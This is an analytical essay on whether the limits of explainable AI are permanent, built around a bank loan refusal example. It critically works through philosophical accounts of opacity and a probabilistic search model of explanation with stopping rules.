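# Whether the limits on explaining AI decisions are permanent

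## What it means to explain an AI decision, and what would make a limit permanent

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Programmers could read the rules of older AI systems because they had written them by hand, but machine learning systems get their rules from data, and often nobody can say what those rules are. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates XAI as an organised field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It credits the European Union's data protection regulation, adopted the same year, with a "right to explanation" for decisions that algorithms make. Researchers still disagree about whether the remaining difficulty comes from immature methods or is permanent.

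Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. An applicant submits her income, debts, repayment record and a few dozen other facts. The network turns them into a single score, and the bank refuses her because the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. The applicant, one of the bank's engineers and the financial regulator all ask for an explanation, but they want different things.

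If an applicant asks why the bank refused her a loan, a useful answer might be that she would have got it with 4,000 euros less debt. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* counts such counterfactual explanations among the successes of explainable AI, because they show people which changes to their data would have brought the outcome they wanted. The bank can find one by feeding the network altered copies of her application and watching the output, without examining the network's internals.

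The engineer wants to know which internal steps led the network from the application to the number behind the refusal. The 4,000-euro counterfactual does little to show this, because different mechanisms could produce it. The network may have weighed her debt directly, or it may have used debt as part of an internal proxy for her age.

The regulator wants to know how the network behaves in general, including on kinds of application that nobody has submitted yet. Kästner and Crook argue that no number of answers about single decisions adds up to this. Creel (2020) shows why in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* by noting that some paths through a program are easy to follow, such as one that ends immediately in an error message. An application with no date of birth might take that path through the bank's software, and anyone could trace it without learning how the software handles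 other applications.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses "explainer" for the party that gives an explanation and "explainee" for the party that receives it. Here the explainer is usually an AI system, though an engineer may stand in for it, and the explainee is usually a person. A local explanation covers one decision, or decisions on similar inputs, while a global explanation covers all of a model's behaviour. The regulator needs a global explanation. The applicant and the engineer want local ones, though only the engineer needs to look inside the model.

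An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. Suppose the bank's letter gives a short credit history as the reason, when the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode. The letter is unfaithful, even if it is clear and she believes it. The 4,000-euro answer is true but leaves nearly everything out. A completely faithful explanation would leave out nothing, which is a severe standard. Many XAI methods explain a model by building a simpler one to stand in for it, and Afroogh and colleagues point out that a stand-in with perfect fidelity and completeness would equal the original.

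### Weights, activations, and why a full list of them is not yet an explanation

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. Training fixes the weights, which are then the same for every applicant. A unit's output for a particular applicant is its activation.

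An invented unit shows the arithmetic. Let the applicant's debts be 0.6 of her yearly income, and let her have missed two payments and spent one year in her job. The unit has weights of 3, 0.8 and −0.5 for these facts and a constant of −1, and its rule is to replace any negative sum with zero:

$$\max(0,\; 3\times 0.6 + 0.8\times 2 - 0.5\times 1 - 1) = 1.9$$

If this unit were the whole model, and the bank refused everyone who scored above 1, the weights would come close to explaining the decision. Debt added 1.8 to her score, missed payments added 1.6, and her year in the job took off 0.5. But networks in use have millions or billions of weights. There, the 1.9 is an input to many further units, each of which combines it with the outputs of neighbouring units, and the weights alone don't show what the 1.9 stands for. It might track something like financial strain, or something that bankers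 have no word for.

There is no design document to consult either. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on past loans, and no person picks a weight for a reason. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, and concludes that people have to study them much as natural scientists study nature.

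So the engineer can have every detail of the computation and still lack the explanation she asked for. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, grants that we could in theory reproduce any decision and inspect it in as much detail as we liked. He argues that this isn't enough, because someone still has to summarise the weights and activations and put them in context, and they may be at the wrong level of abstraction. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making the same point about water. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is not obvious how anyone would find the turbulence or the temperature in it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the corresponding problem for neural networks as an explanatory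 gap between low-level mechanisms and abstract descriptions of behaviour.

The engineer already has access to the numbers, but that is different from having an explanation. Someone may still find one, as physicists found temperature.

### Finding out and getting across

To explain the refusal, somebody has to find out what the network computed and convey it to a person who did not know. The first task is interpretability, and an interpretability tool is a method for doing it. "Explanation technique" is a broader term for any method of producing or conveying an explanation, including interpretability tools.

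Knowing why a model made a decision doesn't ensure that someone can explain it to the person affected. Truong and colleagues illustrate this with a loan refusal. An expert explains the decision using feature importance scores (numbers that rate how much each input mattered) and the training settings. The explanation is accurate but means nothing to a customer who has never studied machine learning. The expert knows things that would help, such as that the scores work rather like the factors in an ordinary credit assessment, but may not think of that comparison in a short conversation. A better interpretability tool would give the expert more information about the decision but wouldn't help them decide where to start.

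The reverse failure, an explanation that is readable but not known to be faithful, is at least as common. LIME, a widely used technique, queries a model many times with inputs similar to one case and fits a simple formula to the outputs. Creel describes its use in medicine, where it gives doctors a readable rationale for a diagnosis that came without one. But LIME deliberately ignores the model's internals, and Sarkar notes that some critics reject all such methods because nothing guarantees that their explanations reflect what the model is doing.

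This matters for any argument about permanence, because a proof that conveying an explanation must sometimes fail would not affect interpretability research, and a perfect interpretability tool would not help the expert in the loan example.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers usually discuss these problems as opacity, and most start from Humphreys' definition. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether the result is justified. This varies with the person. For example, one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

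On this definition, opacity is always relative to a knower. The refusal can be opaque to the applicant and less so to the engineer, and something that is essentially opaque to human beings need not be so to another kind of knower. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. Ratti (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks under the name "representational opacity". The machine, not the programmer, constructs the network's internal representations and spreads them over many units, so people can only infer what they refer to. Ratti thinks Humphreys drew too pessimistic a conclusion from this, since scientists who use such networks keep meaningful control over other parts of the work.

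In 2016 work that much of the later literature takes up, Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity. The bank may keep its model secret. The applicant may lack the training to read it. Finally, machine learning works by mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions, which doesn't match the scale on which people reason. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for the applicant's lack of training, so only the mismatch looks like a candidate for a permanent limit. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that people who are fully competent to understand a model may still fail to because it has too many connections for anyone to go through.

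Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. In the loan case, this is the rule the network uses to score people. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, which here means how the network's code and weights implement the scoring rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data, such as whether someone typed the applicant's monthly income into the box for yearly income. It is possible to have any one of these without the others. In a small enough network, a person could trace every unit's response to the application and still not know what rule the network had learned, or how much each unit contributed to the result.

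Creel uses this to argue against Humphreys, who wrote in an earlier book that computational science must stop insisting on transparency where opacity cannot be eliminated. He also wrote that slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step would in principle make it transparent. Creel replies that speed was never the real obstacle, because someone who checked every step of a long program, which could take more than a lifetime, might still not understand how the steps work together. She also considers it premature to give up on transparency, because partial transparency of the right kind is often enough for the purpose. Catching the mistyped income, for example, requires only run transparency.

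### Three kinds of limit

Limits described as "essential" or "in principle" are not always permanent. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle, which no human is in a position to understand. One reason they give for opacity in principle is that the underlying mathematics or natural laws "may not (yet) be known". But people may later learn what they do not yet know, so it is safer to sort limits by what would have to change for them to disappear.

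An unconditional limit is one that no technique could remove. Suppose an explanation has to fit on one page of 3,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30. The number of possible pages has about 4,400 digits, while the number of possible settings for a small network with a million 16-bit weights has about 4.8 million digits. No language or code can give every setting its own page, so a one-page explanation cannot in general identify exactly which network it describes. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) offers a similar proof about behaviour instead of weights: when an AI performs well in a complex environment, an explanation of it cannot be both interpretable to people and completely faithful. Such results hold only for the standard of explanation they assume. The page count rules out a complete one-page account of every possible network, but a page could still tell an applicant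 what she wanted to know about a decision.

A conditional limit lasts only as long as some stated assumption holds. One example comes from Humphreys' discussion of the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, whose equations a computer has to solve numerically in a great many small steps. He accepts that the opacity between the model and its application would disappear if mathematicians invented functions that solved such equations outright. It seems to follow that a process can be "essentially" opaque by Humphreys' definition and still fall under a conditional limit, since new mathematics could replace the process that people were unable to follow.

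A current limit is a limit of today's methods. It may last for decades, but there is no argument that it must. Suppose the bank retrains its network every month and a thorough review takes three months. Wood and Rebera describe this situation, in which new versions make a model obsolete before anyone has finished examining it. The obstacle is serious, but faster reviews or less frequent retraining would remove it.

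### The claim of 2025 and the view against it

Truong and colleagues, who work at two business schools, claim that explanation can fail even when both parties are rational, honest and motivated, communicate perfectly and already share some knowledge. Their argument does not depend on secrecy, poor communication or an inability to read the model's internals. They treat explanation as a search for shared concepts from which the explainer can reach the thing to be explained. Because time is finite and searching uses resources, it can be rational to stop before the search succeeds. They write that this limit is "not a temporary limitation that better explanation techniques will necessarily overcome", and attribute it to the dynamics of search under uncertainty and the structure of knowledge networks (the concepts a party holds, with links between those that fit together). In their view, people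 may therefore always have to take some outputs of complex AI systems on trust, even when the systems work exactly as intended.

The opposing view is that better techniques can remove the difficulty. Kästner and Crook propose studying a complex network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour down into sub-functions, locating the parts that perform them, and intervening on those parts to see what changes. They expect this to take more time and labour than existing XAI methods, but to uncover how a system works as a whole, which would let people anticipate its behaviour in new situations. Better techniques could also fit explanations to their audience. Sarkar cites research on human explanation which found that people choose what to say based on what they think the listener believes. An AI system could do the same if it kept a user model, an estimate of what the explainee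 knows, and updated it during the conversation. It might then start with the comparison to an ordinary credit assessment that the expert in the loan example never found.

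## The argument that explanation is a search for shared concepts

In the loan example, the expert knew a comparison that would have helped the customer but did not think of it in time. Truong and colleagues built a mathematical model of this kind of failure. They use "explanation" broadly, to mean giving someone reasons to accept a proposition. Following research on how people learn, they assume that a person accepts a new idea when it connects to something they already know.

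### Two networks and a search

In the model, the nodes of a knowledge network can be concepts, topics or beliefs. The explainer's network, R, has $N_R$ nodes, and the explainee's, E, has $N_E$. Both networks are finite because learning takes effort. Neither party can see the other's network, so they find out what they have in common only by attempting the explanation.

The target concept, $R_0$, is a node in R. The overlap, K, consists of the $N_K$ concepts that both parties hold. The target is outside K, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain. The explainer therefore has to find a concept in K that is connected to the target by a path of links in R. The explainer can then pass on the links along that path, and the explainee's network grows until it includes the target.

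Truong and colleagues give the example of a molecular biologist who wants to explain protein folding to a computer scientist. The computer scientist may know nothing about amino acids, but both of them know about optimisation, and the biologist could start there if she thought of it.

The loan case works the same way. Suppose an engineer has worked out that the bank's network relies on a quantity that combines debt, missed payments and time in a job, and thinks of it as "financial strain". At step 0, the engineer states this target concept, and the applicant doesn't follow. The engineer then tries one related concept per step, first feature importance, then the training data, then the distribution of scores, but none of them means anything to the applicant. Eventually the engineer mentions the way a bank clerk goes through a household budget. The applicant recognises this, and from there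 the engineer can easily get to financial strain.

Each new concept the explainer tries must be linked to one already tried. At a dead end, the explainer goes back to the most recent concept with untried neighbours. Truong and colleagues want this rule to reflect how people usually reason, through chains of related ideas.

### Earlier accounts of why explanation fails

Researchers who study organisations had already identified several reasons why knowledge fails to pass from one person to another, and Truong and colleagues deliberately assume most of them away. People may gain by withholding what they know, so in the model both parties are honest, receive the same benefit B if the explanation succeeds, and incur a cost c(t) at each step t. The model also assumes perfect communication, which rules out messages that get garbled or mean different things to different people.

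Knowledge can also be tacit. Truong and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1958 book *Personal Knowledge* for the idea that people may know more than they can tell. A baker may feel when dough is ready but be unable to describe the feeling. The model has no tacit concepts, because the explainer can put every node in R into words.

Another obstacle is that the explainee may lack background knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use depends largely on the related knowledge it already has. They based this partly on how individuals learn. Truong and colleagues accept that an explanation has to build on related knowledge, but they assume the explainee has some, so K is never empty.

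Truong and colleagues argue that explanation can fail even without these obstacles. In their account, two people who want to agree, can say everything they know and understand each other perfectly will eventually resolve their differences in knowledge only if related knowledge exists and somebody finds it. Cohen and Levinthal had already identified the first difficulty, that related knowledge might be missing. Truong and colleagues add the need to find it.

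They also assume, generously, that the explainee accepts any path from a shared concept to the target, however long, so the links within the explainee's own network make no difference. In the protein example, both scientists have the concept of energy states, but the biologist connects it to thermodynamics and the computer scientist to the efficiency of algorithms. Energy states still count as common ground in the model, though in a real conversation they could just as easily cause a misunderstanding.

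These assumptions make the result stronger, because a failure under ideal conditions can't be due to bad faith or poor communication. But Truong and colleagues also claim that communication between AI systems and people comes quite close to these conditions, partly because machines can articulate tacit knowledge. This seems doubtful for neural networks, since a unit may track something that, much like tacit knowledge, nobody can put into words. Assuming that machines can articulate it means assuming that interpretability research has already succeeded, so the model covers only what happens after somebody has found out why the network refused the loan.

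### How long the search takes

Truong and colleagues derive their results for a complete graph, a network where every node has a link to every other. This makes the problem much simpler, because any shared concept is only one link from the target and the explainer doesn't have to find a path. Every untried concept is a neighbour, so the rule about moving to neighbours no longer restricts anything. The explainer picks concepts one at a time, without repeats, until the explainee recognises one. If the explainer has no information about which concepts the explainee knows, this is like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back.

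After the explainer has stated the target and failed, $N_R - 1$ concepts remain. By draw t, another t − 1 have failed, which leaves $N_R - t$. All $N_K$ shared concepts are still among them, so the chance of success on draw t, given that every earlier draw failed, is

$$\frac{N_K}{N_R - t}$$

To find the average length of the search, imagine all $N_R - 1$ concepts laid out in the random order in which the explainer would try them. The $N_K$ shared concepts divide the others into $N_K + 1$ groups: one before the first shared concept, one after the last, and one between each neighbouring pair. Some groups may be empty, but no group is likelier to be large than any other, so each contains $(N_R - 1 - N_K)/(N_K + 1)$ concepts on average. The explainer has to get through the first group and then make one more draw. If T is the number of draws up to and including the first success, then

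$$E(T) = \frac{N_R - 1 - N_K}{N_K + 1} + 1 = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

Suppose the explainer holds 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with the explainee. The first draw succeeds with probability 10/299, or about 3.3%, and the average search takes 300/11, or about 27 draws. About half of all searches end within 20 draws, but roughly one in six takes more than 50. If the applicant gives up after ten attempts, the explanation fails about 71% of the time, even though ten suitable concepts were available.

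However, an engineer and an applicant with unlimited patience would always succeed. Only 289 of the concepts are of no use, so a shared one must come up by the 290th draw. Truong and colleagues write in their abstract that explanation is "sometimes impossible", but for complete graphs they prove only that it can take longer than it is worth. If each attempt took a minute, the average search would take 27 minutes and the longest nearly five hours.

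Under the formula, each additional shared concept shortens the average search by less than the one before. With 300 concepts in the explainer's network, the average search takes 150 draws if the parties share one concept, 50 if they share five, and fewer than ten if they share thirty. A second shared concept saves 50 draws, while an eleventh saves about two. This contradicts Truong and colleagues' conclusion that there is a critical mass of shared knowledge above which explanation suddenly becomes much easier. A threshold appears only if the parties have a fixed amount of time. For example, if an applicant allows ten attempts, the applicant and the engineer need to share about 29 concepts for the average search to fit within that limit.

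### Whether a complete graph is the best case

Truong and colleagues cite cognitive science research which found that real knowledge networks are sparse and hierarchical, not complete graphs. They argue that this structure can only make explanation harder, because an explainer who must follow links may start in the wrong direction. They therefore describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of explanation.

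This doesn't seem right in general. Suppose the engineer's 300 concepts form a single chain with the target at one end. If the ten shared concepts come directly after the target, the first draw succeeds, but if they are at the far end, the engineer needs 290 draws. If they are scattered at random along the chain, the average is 300/11, as in the complete graph, because the engineer tries one new concept per step and every position is equally likely to hold a shared concept. The same holds for a connected network of any shape, as long as returning to an earlier concept takes no draws, as in the model. So a sparse network makes explanation harder only when the shared concepts tend to be far from the target, and makes it easier when they tend to be close.

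As an extension, Truong and colleagues discuss networks that fall into separate pieces, where the gaps between pieces stand for beliefs that are truly incompatible. If the target were in a piece of the explainer's network that contained no shared concept, no amount of searching would help. This would be a much more serious limit than a shortage of time, but they do not work out any results for it. In their example, a climate scientist talks to a sceptic whose scientific concepts and sceptical beliefs are in separate pieces, and the scientist can still succeed through the scientific concepts.

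### The premises and the conclusion

The argument from the model to the permanence of the limit can be written as five premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a target concept, the explainer has to connect it to a concept that the explainee already holds.
2. The explainer does not know in advance which concepts those are.
3. Every attempt to find one costs time.
4. It can therefore be rational to give up before finding a shared concept, even though one exists.
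5. For a given overlap, the search takes longer the more the explainer knows.
6. So better explanation techniques need not remove the limit.

The calculation above only partly supports the fourth premise. It shows that a search can be long, but whether giving up is rational also depends on how the parties revise their estimate of the overlap after each failure.

The fifth premise follows directly from the formula. If the explainer holds 3,000 concepts instead of 300 and the overlap stays at 10, the average search takes 273 draws instead of 27. Truong and colleagues see a tension here, because the depth of knowledge that makes an AI system valuable also makes its decisions harder to explain. But the premise holds only "for a given overlap". If the overlap also grew tenfold, to 100, the average search would take about 30 draws, barely more than the original 27.

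An odd consequence is that better interpretability could make explanation harder. Suppose a new tool lets the engineer identify 50 more concepts inside the bank's network, and the applicant knows none of them. The engineer now has 350 concepts to search, and the average search lengthens from 27 draws to 32. This result assumes that the engineer chooses at random, but an engineer would probably favor a household budget over an obscure technical concept.

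The step to the conclusion is weakest in its treatment of technique. The formula has no term for the quality of the explainer's technique because the explainer only tries concepts in random order. If the explainer could work out which concepts to try first, perhaps with a good user model, the second premise would be false and the formula would no longer apply. A technique that made each attempt much quicker would weaken the third premise. The argument still holds for techniques that don't change the search, including any tool that only reveals more about the AI system.

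Truong and colleagues first conclude that better techniques will not "necessarily overcome" the limit, which leaves open the possibility that some technique will. In the next sentences they go further, calling the limit a fundamental constraint and suggesting that trust may be permanently necessary. Their premises support the cautious claim. To support the stronger one, they would also need to show that no technique can give explainers enough information about what their listeners know.

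### Teaching a concept and giving the cause of a decision

This may also be the wrong model for AI decisions. It describes how one party teaches another a concept, whereas a faithful explanation of a decision has to match what caused it. In the model, a link means only that two ideas fit together, so the path from the shared concept to the target need not follow what the AI system actually did.

An example from Truong and colleagues shows the difference. A doctor uses a diagnostic system based on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Truong and colleagues suggest that an engineer would do better to compare the trees to second opinions, which doctors already understand, than to start with the mathematics of gradient descent. The comparison is a good way to teach someone what a random forest is, but it applies equally to every diagnosis, so the doctor still doesn't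 know why this patient received this one. The mention of gradient descent is also a mistake, because that method trains neural networks and ordinary random forests don't use it. If the engineer's network of concepts linked random forests to gradient descent, and the doctor knew some calculus, an explanation based on that link would still be a success under the paper's model of explanation.

One could repair the model by counting only the shared concepts that lead to a faithful explanation. This would make the limit tighter. If only three of the ten shared concepts qualified, the average search would take 75 draws instead of 27.

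But many explanations of decisions don't involve teaching a concept. The applicant who would have got her loan with 4,000 euros less debt already knows what debt is. She didn't know that it made the difference in her case. Truong and colleagues could reply that nodes can be beliefs as well as concepts, so the target might be the belief that her debt led to the refusal. That is fair, but the applicant already has the concept of debt, which is an obvious neighbour of that belief, and any sensible explainer would try it first. The search problem looks serious mainly where an AI system relies on something for which the explainee has no concept, like the engineer's "financial strain". How often this happens depends on the AI system and the person, and can't be worked out from the model.

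### A theoretical result without data

Truong and colleagues produced their graphs by simulating their own equations, and they report no observations of people or AI systems explaining anything. The figures of 300 concepts and 10 shared ones are settings from one of those simulations, not estimates of any real overlap.

This would be hard, partly because the count depends on how finely one divides concepts. If every concept splits in two for both parties, as "debt" might split into credit-card debt and mortgage debt, the average search hardly changes, from about 27 draws to 29. But experts usually make finer distinctions than other people. If only the engineer's unshared concepts split, the average roughly doubles, although nobody has learned anything new.

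Although the model uses no data, it shows that goodwill, clear communication and some common knowledge don't guarantee a successful explanation within a limited time. It can't show how common such failures are, or that they will continue as techniques improve.

The work has also had little outside scrutiny. A computer science bibliography still listed Truong and colleagues only as a preprint in October 2025, and there doesn't seem to be a published reply. The preprint contains some slips. For example, it says the overlap has $N_R$ nodes where it must mean $N_K$, and it presents the chance that a draw succeeds after earlier failures as the overall chance that it succeeds. Neither slip affects the formula for the average.

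To test the central idea, researchers could ask experts to explain AI decisions to strangers in ten minutes, and give half of the experts a list of concepts their listener knows. If the main obstacle is finding the concepts that expert and listener share, the experts with a list should succeed far more often. If they do no better, the difficulty must come from something this model of explanation leaves out, such as listeners who reject long chains of reasoning or experts who don't really know why the system decided as it did.

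## When it is rational to stop explaining

An engineer who has tried ten comparisons on a loan applicant without success has to decide whether to try an eleventh. The formula for the average search doesn't settle this, because it requires the number of shared concepts, which she can only estimate. Each failure is evidence about that number, so Truong and colleagues give both parties the same prior belief, which assigns a probability to each possible number of shared concepts, and revise it after each attempt.

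### What a failed attempt shows about the overlap

A failure changes the odds that the next attempt will succeed in two opposite ways. It removes a useless concept from those still to try, so the rest look slightly more promising. But failures are also more likely when the overlap is small, so the engineer should lower her estimate of that overlap.

Just before attempt t, $N_R - t$ concepts remain. If i of them are shared, the attempt fails with probability $(N_R - t - i)/(N_R - t)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possible i by this fraction and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Large overlaps lose the most. Let $\mu_t$ be the mean of the belief before the attempt, and $V_t$ its variance, which measures how unsure the parties are. After a failure, the mean becomes

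$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - \frac{V_t}{N_R - t - \mu_t}$$

The estimate falls after every failure unless the parties were already certain, and it falls further the less sure they were. Since $N_R - t - 1$ concepts are left, the next attempt succeeds with probability $\mu_{t+1}/(N_R - t - 1)$. Its expected benefit is that probability times B, the value of a successful explanation.

Truong and colleagues start with a uniform prior, under which every overlap from zero to $N_R - 1$ is equally likely. With 300 concepts in the engineer's network, the mean overlap is 149.5 out of 299, so the first attempt is worth B/2. After one failure, the mean drops to about 99.3 out of 298, and the second attempt is worth B/3. The third is worth B/4, and so on.

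To see why this pattern holds, suppose every concept has a difficulty, and the applicant knows exactly those concepts that are easier than her own level, which could fall anywhere in the ranking. After k failures, her level is below the difficulty of all k concepts tried. The next attempt succeeds only if the new concept's difficulty is below her level, which would make it the lowest of k + 2 numbers (her level and the k + 1 difficulties). The new difficulty is equally likely to take any place among them, so the chance is 1/(k + 2).

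Truong and colleagues' expression for the second step differs slightly from their updating rule. For 300 concepts, it gives 0.332B instead of exactly B/3, but it approaches B/3 as the network grows.

The size of the engineer's network does not affect this sequence, because under the uniform prior the estimated overlap grows with the network. Truong and colleagues also conclude that more knowledgeable explainers may see less point in starting. Both this conclusion and the claim that greater knowledge lengthens the search hold only if the overlap stays the same.

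### When a failure makes the next attempt look better

The expected benefit doesn't always fall. Write m for the prior mean, V for the prior variance and N for $N_R - 1$, the number of concepts available at the first attempt. The second attempt is worth more than the first if

$$\frac{m - V/(N - m)}{N - 1} > \frac{m}{N}$$

Multiplying both sides by N(N − 1) and cancelling leaves $m > NV/(N - m)$, or

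$$V < m\left(1 - \frac{m}{N_R - 1}\right)$$

If the parties were already fairly sure about the size of the overlap, a failure raises the value of trying again, because they hardly change their estimate and have one fewer wrong concept to try.

Suppose the applicant has the same known probability, say one in thirty, of knowing each of the engineer's concepts, independently of the others. The variance of the overlap is then exactly at the boundary, $m(1 - m/(N_R - 1))$. The engineer learns nothing from a failure about the concepts she hasn't tried, so the fortieth attempt is worth as much as the first.

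Real knowledge is probably clustered. Someone who knows what a mortgage is probably also knows what interest and collateral are, so the applicant may know many of the engineer's financial concepts or almost none. This clustering pushes the variance above the boundary, where a failed explanation makes it less likely that the next one will succeed.

Truong and colleagues simulated the effect for an explainer with 300 concepts and a prior mean of 10. They used a bell-shaped prior, cut off at zero overlap, and varied the ratio of its variance to its mean. For these settings, the boundary ratio is about 0.97. The middle two columns below show the result of applying the updating rule to a single failure, starting from a chance of 3.3445% on the first attempt.

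| Variance-to-mean ratio | Estimated overlap after one failure | Chance on the second attempt | Expected benefit in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.98 | 3.350% | rises, then falls |
| 1 | 9.97 | 3.344% | falls throughout |
| 2 | 9.93 | 3.332% | falls throughout |
| 5 | 9.83 | 3.298% | falls throughout |

One failure barely matters in any of these cases, but the differences add up. By a rough calculation, the chance of success at a ratio of 0.5 rises to about 4.5% and starts to fall only after nearly 200 failures. By then, even a confident engineer has to consider that the overlap may be much smaller than she thought.

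Truong and colleagues conclude that confidence about the size of the overlap can sustain an explanation until it succeeds. In their model, though, confidence means low variance, not optimism, so an engineer who is confident that she shares almost nothing with the applicant may never start. Confidence can also be mistaken. If she is certain that they share ten concepts when they share none, it will take 290 failures to change her mind, and she will waste the applicant's time.

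### Stopping after 19 failures

Under the stopping rule, the parties stop when the expected benefit of the next attempt doesn't outweigh the resources it would take.

Suppose the engineer and the applicant have the uniform prior, and each attempt takes time worth B/20. For example, a successful explanation might be worth twenty minutes of their time and each attempt might take one minute. After k failures, the next attempt is worth B/(k + 2). They should make the first 18 attempts, because each is worth more than the time it takes. The nineteenth is worth exactly B/20, so they lose nothing on average by making it. After 19 failures, the next attempt is worth only B/21, so they stop.

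Now suppose they in fact share 10 of the engineer's 300 concepts. The chance that 19 random attempts miss all ten is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{9} \frac{280 - j}{299 - j} \approx 0.51$$

So an honest, well-informed and motivated pair would give up about half the time, without any mistake in their reasoning, even though ten concepts would have worked. Truong and colleagues set out to prove this result, and it does follow from their assumptions.

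Something similar happens in other problems where people learn by trying. *Bandit problems with Levy payoff processes* (2009) analyses a player who chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may be good or bad. Under its assumptions, the best strategy is to give up the risky option once the probability that it is good falls below a cut-off. A player who follows this strategy and has bad luck early will sometimes abandon a good option. In the loan case, the safe option might be to accept the bank's decision on trust, or to apply elsewhere.

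The 51% failure rate applies when the pair shares only ten concepts, far fewer than the roughly 150 the prior expects. Across the whole prior, the chance that all 19 attempts fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on up to 19/20, which comes to 1/20. This includes the 1-in-300 chance that there was no overlap at all, so the probability of failure despite some overlap is 1/20 − 1/300, or about 4.7%. On average, the pair makes only about 3.5 attempts.

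However, the uniform prior is generous. Under it, an engineer expects a member of the public to know half of her concepts, which is probably too many. With the prior mean of 10 used in the simulation, the first attempt would be worth about B/30, so at a cost of B/20 the pair wouldn't begin. Explanation would always fail, whatever the overlap. The failure rate can thus be 4.7% or 100% depending on the prior, and Truong and colleagues give no evidence about which priors people hold. Their result therefore shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common.

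### If the parties know how much they share

Much of the pessimism comes from not knowing the size of the overlap. Suppose the engineer and the applicant learn from a questionnaire that they share exactly ten concepts, but not which ten. The variance of the overlap is then zero, so failures no longer lower the estimate of its size. The chance that the next attempt succeeds rises from 3.3% at the start to 5% after 100 failures and 10% after 200.

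If every attempt is equally burdensome, stopping partway makes no sense here. An attempt that was worth making at 3.3% is still worth making at 5%. The pair might reasonably decide not to start, but if they had good reason to start, they should go on until they succeed. The fourth premise of the argument, that it can be rational to give up before finding a shared concept, therefore requires either uncertainty about the overlap or attempts that become more burdensome over time. Truong and colleagues allow for the second, which is realistic, since the bank may close at five o'clock, for example. But a deadline would stop the search whatever anyone believed about the overlap.

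Even a little information changes the picture. Truong and colleagues assume that an overlap exists, but the parties in their model don't know this, and the uniform prior leaves open the possibility that it is empty. If the engineer and the applicant knew that they shared at least one concept, and otherwise found every size equally likely, the value of an attempt after k failures would be

$$\frac{300\,B}{(k+2)(299-k)}$$

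This falls to about B/75 halfway through the search and then climbs back to B, because if all the other concepts have failed, the last one must be the shared one. At a cost of B/20 per attempt, the pair would stop after 20 failures instead of 19, which is hardly an improvement. But if each attempt cost less than about B/76, they would continue until they succeeded.

### A rule that looks only one step ahead

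The stopping rule is to continue only if the next attempt is worthwhile on its own. This leaves out the possibility that a failed attempt will make later ones more valuable, so the rule may be wrong when it favours stopping, though it is always right when it favours continuing. A textbook chapter, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, calls this a one-stage look-ahead rule and sets out when it can be relied on.

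Suppose both parties know that they share exactly one concept out of 300. The first attempt is worth B/299, so if each attempt costs B/200, they give up immediately under the rule. But a full search is certain to succeed and takes 150 attempts on average, so it would bring in B at an average cost of 0.75B. They should therefore have started and continued after every failure until they succeeded.

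The chapter proves that the one-step rule is optimal if the number of steps is finite and the problem is monotone, meaning that once the rule favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later step, whatever happens. The 19-failure example is monotone because the expected benefit falls after every failure while the cost stays the same. The chapter gives a similar example, in which a proofreader doesn't know how many misprints a text contains and has to weigh the cost of another reading against the misprints it would probably catch. If the expected catch shrinks with each reading, the one-step rule is optimal, and in one version of the problem the proofreader can fix the number of readings in advance. The engineer and the applicant could likewise agree on a limit of 19 before they start, since all they can learn along the way is that they have failed again.

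When the benefit rises at first, the problem isn't monotone, and looking a step or two further ahead may not be enough. In the chapter's statistical example, someone pays a small amount for each observation. Stopping at once seems best if they look only one or two observations ahead, but continuing seems better if they also consider stopping at the forty-first.

The rule can therefore make rational people seem to give up too soon. The size of this error depends on how many concepts the parties share. If they know that they share ten, the rule is wrong only when an attempt costs between about B/30 and B/27. If they know that they share one, it is wrong for any cost between B/299 and B/150. So the rule is least reliable for pairs who know they have very little in common, and explanation also takes longest for these pairs.

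### If attempts become a hundred times cheaper

The other way to test the argument is to change the cost. Suppose the engineer and the applicant still have the uniform prior, but each attempt costs B/2,000 instead of B/20. By the stopping rule, they should continue until 1,999 attempts have failed. The engineer has only 299 concepts, so they try all of them if necessary, and explanation fails only if there was no overlap.

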